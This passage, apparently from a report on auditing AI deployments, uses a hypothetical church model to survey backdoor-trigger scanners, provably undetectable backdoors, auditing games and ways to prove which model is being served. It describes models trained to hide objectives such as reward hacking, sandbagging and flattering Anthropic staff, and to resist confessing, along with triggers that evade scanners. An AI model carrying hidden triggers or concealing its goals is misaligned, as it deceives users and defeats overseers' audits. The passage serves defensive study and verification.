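Other methods try to recover the trigger itself. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for model files, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It relies on three signatures of a backdoored model:

1. **Attention and randomness.** When the trigger is in the prompt, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the other words, and its output becomes much less random.
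2. **Leaked training data.** When a prompt contains only the special markers that normally structure a chat, the model tends to reproduce parts of the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
3. **Fuzzy triggers.** Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, and in some models a single token will do.

The scanner collects text the model has memorised, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signatures. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports that it is effective and raises few false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that what appears to be the same scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm.

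Microsoft warns that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, such as one repeated sentence. A change of doctrine may not look like that. Suppose the church's model normally answers "sunset" 95% of the time and "nightfall" 5%, and a trigger reverses the two. The usual measure of randomness is entropy:

H = −(sum of p × log₂ p over the possible answers)

The entropy is about 0.29 bits both before and after the reversal, so the change in randomness that the scanner looks for would be missing. The second signature, leaked examples, isn't universal either. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of it in a model they had backdoored.

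Khilar's method checks a suspect model without running it. It measures how strongly the changes in the weights act on each token in the vocabulary, then compares each token's score with its scores in a few harmless fine-tuned versions of the same base model. In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with users' wrong answers, and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, but these had well under a billion weights, so the result may not carry over to a typical doctrinal model. Khilar also found that attackers who know the method can defeat it.

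All these methods examine the model's weights, so they will miss a condition that a deployer has added elsewhere. Srivastav and colleagues, for example, produced hidden slants with unmodified models, using only instructions, routing and simple rules.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better tools may never find every backdoor in a set of weights. In 2022 Goldwasser and others proved that, under certain assumptions, somebody can plant a backdoor that no auditor can detect in a reasonable amount of computing time, even with access to all the weights.

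According to Khilar's summary, the proof covers two kinds of two-layer network, random Fourier feature networks and random ReLU networks. Training does not change the random numbers in their first layer. The proof assumes that no efficient program can solve two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis. Both involve finding a faint pattern hidden in a large collection of vectors that look random. The person who builds the network can hide such a pattern in the first layer and use it as a secret key, and the numbers will still look random to anyone else.

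Later researchers obtained similar results for pretrained image models. Another group proved that for some deeper networks even an auditor with unlimited computing power would fail. These results all assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, so none of them covers a language model fine-tuned on examples. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that an auditor can use the weights to reconstruct any trigger a model can learn from poisoned examples. If that is right, auditors have a better chance against someone who slips examples into the training data than against a deployer, who can construct the weights however they like.

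The theorem also assumes that the auditor has only the suspect model. An auditor with a copy of the approved weights could compare them with the suspect model's and detect a change, even if nobody could work out what the change does.

### Investigating with answers alone

Most outsiders can only question the model, and models with narrow hidden loyalties have already passed audits based on answers alone. Researchers use auditing games to measure how well such audits work. In these games, investigators try to identify a behaviour that others have planted in a model.

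Sheshadri and colleagues summarise a 2025 game in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, or getting high marks in training by exploiting flaws in the grading. Three of four human teams discovered the objective. In another game that year, questioning alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Such games are hard to repeat because the players learn the answer.

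AuditBench replaces the human teams with an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It has 56 models based on Llama 3.3, covering 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour in two ways, through documents describing it or example conversations. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

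| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and having the model continue raw text from many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, and having the model write the user's messages from many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat, and choosing the first words of the model's answers to many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat, and transcripts from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
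| Chat, and changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Having the model write the user's messages worked especially well for detecting one conditional behaviour. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everybody else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone. When it made the models write messages as users, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts with one version and 14 of 16 with another. The church's model might similarly invent users who mention business trips. But a public chat app rarely gives this kind of control over the input, so an auditor would need fuller access.

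The agent's success rate varied greatly with how the models had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the more effective training against confessing.

Tools that read the model's internal activity raised the average success rate in the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but tended to lower it in the groups with more effective training. Minder and colleagues achieved 91%, but their agent could compare each model with its earlier version, whereas these tools examined only the suspect model. Their scoring was also different.

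A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better. But every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, which gave the agent an advantage that a real auditor lacks. The success rates therefore don't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

### Why most alarms can be false

When the behaviour is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a detector catches 95% of slanted answers and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones, and one answer in 1,000 is slanted. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are slanted, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal answers. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged answers, or about 2%, are actually slanted.

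Srivastav and colleagues use the general formula for this share, which is called precision:

precision = (s × r) / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

Here s is the share of slanted answers that the detector catches, f is the share of normal answers that it wrongly flags, and r is the share of all answers that are slanted.

One study tested ten language models as detectors on 4,000 pairs of prompts and answers, half of them with an obvious manipulation such as a political slant or an emotional appeal. When told which kind of manipulation to look for, GPT-4.1 missed 12% of the cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the normal answers. When not told, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. At those rates, if one answer in 1,000 were manipulated, about one in 240 of GPT-4.1's alarms would be correct. Also without being told the kind of manipulation, o3 missed 52% of the cases, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2% but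 wrongly flagged 66% of the normal answers. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more accurate, but the same calculation applies to their error rates.

Independent repeat checks help here too. With the detector that catches 95% of slanted answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others, about 27% of the answers flagged by two independent checks are really slanted. With three checks, this rises to about 87%. Running the same detector again isn't an independent check, because it will probably repeat its mistake.

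Counting alarms separately for each topic and type of user works better for conditional behaviour. If the church's model misleads everyone who mentions a business trip, the detector will flag about 95 of 100 answers to them and about 5 of 100 answers to people visiting family. Slanted answers are rare overall but common within the affected group, so the auditor's main difficulty is finding that group.

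An auditor can look for such behaviour by asking the same question repeatedly and changing one detail at a time. With ten details, such as the user's job and reason for travelling, and five options for each, the auditor needs 50 versions of the question. Finding a trigger that combines two details, like the one involving federal employees and policy questions, takes 1,125 versions, which a program can ask in a day. Trying every combination of all ten details would take almost 10 million. An auditor with access to the weights can reduce the work by starting with the subjects that score highest in a comparison of internal activity.

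## Proving which model is being served

An auditor could spend weeks searching the weights of the imagined church's model for hidden triggers, but the work would be wasted if the public app ran a different version. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored lets outsiders rule this out. A deployer can let them do so by publishing a commitment, a short code that identifies the system's exact contents, and then proving that the running service matches it.

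### Hashes of the weights, prompt and library

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Anyone who has the file can recompute its hash and compare. Software developers already depend on this. Ristea and Mavroudis give the example of Git, a version-tracking system that names each saved version of a program by a hash of its contents. A developer can move a label such as "release 2" to a different version, but can't make the old version's hash refer to the new one.

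The church would hash the model's weights, the system prompt and the library. It should also hash the search program, the filters and settings such as temperature, since changing any of these can alter an answer. The list of hashes is called a manifest, and a hash of the manifest identifies the whole release.

For the library, a Merkle tree is more useful than a single hash. A program hashes each document, then hashes the codes in pairs until one code, the root, remains. Removing or editing any document changes the root. If the library has 26,000 documents, the tree has 15 levels, so the service can prove that a decree it cites is in the committed library by sending 15 codes, or 480 bytes.

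Hashing a model takes little time. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights fills 14 gigabytes, which a computer that hashes 500 megabytes a second can process in 28 seconds. But members can only check files they have. The church could publish the hash of the approved prompt and run a different prompt on its server. Similarly, xAI's public archive of Grok's prompts lacked a line that the company later blamed for Grok's behaviour. And a church that rents its model through another company's API doesn't have the weights, so it can't hash them.

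### Signatures and a public log

A digital signature shows who approved a release. The signer uses a private key to produce a code for the manifest, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The church could require signatures from three of its five elders, so no official could approve a new prompt alone. Signatures don't guarantee that everyone gets the same release, though. The elders could sign two manifests, show one to auditors and use the other for travellers.

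A public append-only log makes that harder. The operator adds every signed manifest to a Merkle tree in order of publication and regularly publishes the new root. The operator can then use a few codes to prove that a given manifest is in the log, and that today's log still contains every entry from yesterday's. In a log of a million entries, proving that one manifest is present takes about 20 codes. Web browsers already use such logs to catch falsely issued website certificates. Independent observers have to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could keep two logs and show them to different people.

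The elders can still approve an exemption for travellers, but doing so adds a dated entry to the public log. Members can read what changed if the prompt is public, but learn only that it changed if the prompt is secret.

Nothing described so far ties the running service to the log. A deployer can link them with secure hardware, with a mathematical proof, or by letting somebody re-run the answers.

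### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the machine's own operator cannot read or alter, provided the chip works as designed. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how it encrypts memory, detects tampering, and issues a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. This last function is called attestation. The church could use it as follows:

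1. The chip hashes the software as it starts.
2. That software loads the weights, prompt and library only if their hashes match the manifest.
3. It creates a private signing key that never leaves the protected memory.
4. The chip signs a report containing the software's hash and the matching public key. A chain of certificates links the chip's signature to its manufacturer.
5. The member's app compares the report with the public log, then checks the signature on every answer.

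The software's hash is only useful to members who know what that software does. The church would therefore have to publish the expected hashes and source code that anyone can compile into exactly the same program (a reproducible build). Google's Private AI Compute checks its machines against "internal reference values", according to the technical brief quoted in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. That protects Google against a tampered machine, but an outsider can't repeat the comparison without the values.

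The method works with large models, but how much it slows them depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid ran models of up to 397 billion weights on NVIDIA's B200 chips with protection on and off. Protection reduced the output of a 229-billion-weight model by about 1.5% on four chips and about 3% on eight. With unmodified software, the loss could reach 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. They assumed the protection was secure and did not measure how long attestation takes. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger slowdown than 1.5% to 3% on an older chip. Without protection, a 7-billion-weight model produced 17.7% more text per second and a 30-billion-weight model 21.1% more. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity.

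Anyone who relies on attestation has to trust the chipmakers, whose record is mixed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security review of NVIDIA's system, notes that researchers have found flaws in both the Intel and AMD technology that the system builds on. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret AMD's first chips of this type use to derive the keys that sign their reports. Someone with that secret could presumably forge a report for any software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) cites two further attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which insert a device between the processor and its memory.

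NVIDIA does not intend its H100 to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. That is reasonable when the customer fears a remote hacker, but a church member who distrusts the deployer has to consider physical attacks too, because the deployer may own the building where the server is kept. The church's attestation would be more convincing if an unrelated company kept the machine.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

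A zero-knowledge proof shows that an output follows from committed weights and a given input, without revealing the weights or requiring trust in a chip. In *NanoZK* (2026), one such system, the person checking the proof compares the commitment to the weights with the model's announced identity, which could be an entry in the church's log.

A language model mostly computes very long sums of products, and a method called sumcheck lets somebody verify such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the deployer claims that the values of g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy add up to 9 over the four combinations in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

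1. The deployer adds up over y and sends the formula that remains, 7x + 1. The checker puts in 0 and 1 and gets 1 + 8 = 9, as claimed.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 5. The formula gives 36.
3. The deployer sends g(5, y) = 16y + 10. The checker puts in 0 and 1 and gets 10 + 26 = 36.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 3, gets 58, and confirms that g(5, 3) is 58.

A deployer who claimed 10 would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at no more than one point, so a checker who picks x at random from a huge range of numbers will almost always catch the false formula. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In a real proof, the final value depends on the weights, and the deployer proves it by opening the commitment at that point. For steps that aren't sums, the deployer proves that each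 input-output pair appears in a table of valid pairs.

Proofs take little computation to check but a long time to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists published systems that handle models of up to 13 billion weights. One of them, zkLLM, takes just under 15 minutes to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens at that size. When Xia and colleagues measured zkLLM on one layer of a 7-billion-weight model, proving took 249 to 341 times as long as the ordinary calculation. Systems that prove a whole reply at once avoid repeating work for every new token. The fastest rate the paper lists for Gemma 3, with 270 million weights, is 86 tokens a minute. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take about three and a half minutes, and a model that small could not explain much doctrine.

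In August 2026 the company Attestable claimed to have solved the problem, reporting 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights. If the figure is accurate, proofs would be practical for a model of useful size. But as noze points out, the company labels its results alpha, does not name its proof system or publish the proving time, and has released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the test.

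Lighter methods save computation by checking less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B. The paper's method commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only those along a path through the network. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its scheme adds 0.97% to the running time of a 13-billion-weight model for the deployer and 0.12% for the checker.

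A valid proof can also prove less than it appears to. In the public zkLLM code that Xia and colleagues worked with, the proof was not tied to the values of the weights, so it still passed when only those values changed. An official could have reversed the teaching on fasting and still produced a valid proof. This fault is in one program and can be fixed. Xia and colleagues also describe a problem that lies outside the mathematics. A provider can choose weights that make a large network compute no more than a small one would, and the proof will still pass because the network's calculation was correct.

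### Re-running a sample of answers

An auditor with a trusted copy of the whole system can rerun a recorded question and compare the answers. Checking that the two texts are identical fails, however, even when the service is honest.

The same model can give different answers to the same input because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order in which they add still affects the last ones, and that order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other people are using the service. If "sunset" and "nightfall" are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and then everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter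 and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a 235-billion-weight model answered the same input 1,000 times, always choosing its most probable token, and produced 80 different texts.

Special software can remove this variation when both sides use the same model, program and type of chip. Karvonen and colleagues designed their method for services where that isn't possible. The deployer records the random seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices. The auditor then feeds the question and the finished answer through the reference copy in one pass, which is faster than writing the answer afresh and stops one early difference from derailing the rest. For each possible token the auditor calculates

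z = score + temperature × random number from the shared seed

and the software should have picked the token with the highest z. The measure of suspicion is the gap between that highest z and the z of the token the service actually produced. If "sunset" has 2.30 and the service wrote "nightfall" with 2.25, the gap is 0.05, which rounding could explain. A gap of 3 would need another explanation.

With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Averaging the gaps over 300 tokens separated the approved model almost perfectly from a copy compressed to four bits. Detecting subtler compression took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On the largest model, which had 30 billion weights, the method could not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest services used mixed hardware.

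This requires almost nothing from the deployer, but the auditor needs the weights and suitable hardware. Re-running is much better at detecting conditional behaviour than tests that only compare answers from different dates, because the auditor doesn't have to guess that business trips are the trigger. If the sample includes a real conversation about a business trip, the approved system will give a different answer from the one on record. Members would have to accept that an auditor reads some of their questions, and the deployer must not choose which ones.

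### What a member of the church could detect

Suppose the church publishes a signed manifest covering its open 7-billion-weight model, its prompt and its library, and runs the system on a server. An official then makes one of four changes to exempt travellers from the Friday fast.

| Alteration | Published hash only | Secure hardware with signed answers | Re-run on a reference copy |
|---|---|---|---|
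| Changed prompt | Not detectable | Prompt does not match the manifest | Large gaps in affected answers |
| Removed document | Not detectable | Library does not match the manifest | Different passages when the question concerns that document |
| Swapped model | Not detectable | Weights do not match the manifest | Gaps in most answers |
| Filter outside the secure hardware | Not detectable | Rewritten answers fail the signature check | Displayed answer differs from the re-run |

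The first column assumes that members can't obtain the files the server is using. In the second column, if the official swaps a file, the measured software won't load it. If the official removes that check, the software's hash changes and the report no longer matches the log.

The filter needs more care because it leaves every committed file intact. Suppose the secure hardware produces "travellers may decide for themselves", and a program between it and the app changes this to "travellers are exempt". The signature covers the original words, so the app rejects the altered ones. The filter could instead change the question before it reaches the hardware, for example by adding "assume that travellers are exempt", so the signature must cover the question as well as the answer. A filter that deletes the answer is harder to expose, because the member sees an error and can't tell whether it came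 from censorship or a fault.

All of this depends on the app checking signatures. If the church writes the app, an official can remove the check and route travellers to an ordinary server. Members need an app from someone else, or at least one whose source code others can inspect.

Hashing the documents won't reveal a change in how the search program ranks them. The manifest also has to specify the exact version of that program, and even then a match only shows that the ranking is the approved one.

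### Running the model at home

When the weights are open, a member can avoid most of these measures by downloading the release, checking its hash and running it on a personal computer. Nobody can then alter the prompt, add a filter or route questions elsewhere without access to that computer, and nobody else sees the questions. The church's model takes up about 3.5 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per weight, so many laptops can run it. A model with 397 billion weights would need almost 200 gigabytes at the same compression.

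People who run the model locally still have to trust several things. The manifest has to be genuine, and they can guard against a forgery by getting the church's public key from more than one place. The program that runs the model can insert a default prompt or format questions differently than the church intended. Volunteers often publish compressed copies of open models, and these have different hashes from the original, so the church would need to sign each compressed version it approves. Files in some older model formats can also run hidden code when a user opens them.

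A local copy also does not update itself when the church amends its Charter, so the member has to check the log for a new release. The old copy's hash will still match, so a hash check will not show that the copy is outdated.

### Identity is not fidelity

Every method here compares a running system with an earlier commitment, so a model that was already unfaithful when the elders signed the manifest will pass every check. If an official trained the exemption for business trips into the model before the first release, the hash check will flag any later removal of that exemption as reliably as it flags a change to the Charter.

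Proofs can also cover fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proving that each step used committed data, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. At 2,048 tokens a step, three passes over 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 34 to 63 hours to prove, which is practical for a church. Members would then know that the fine-tuning used only the published examples, but not what the model had generalised from them or what the base model already contained.

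Proof of a model's identity ties a fidelity test to one fixed model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) combines the two by running the evaluation inside secure hardware and publishing the signed result in a public registry. The prototype cost 2.2 times as much as running the model on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics chip. The church could publish its elders' 200 questions and the model's score in this way, next to the hash of the release. A member could then confirm that the system answering today is the one the elders tested, but could not tell from this how it would answer other questions.
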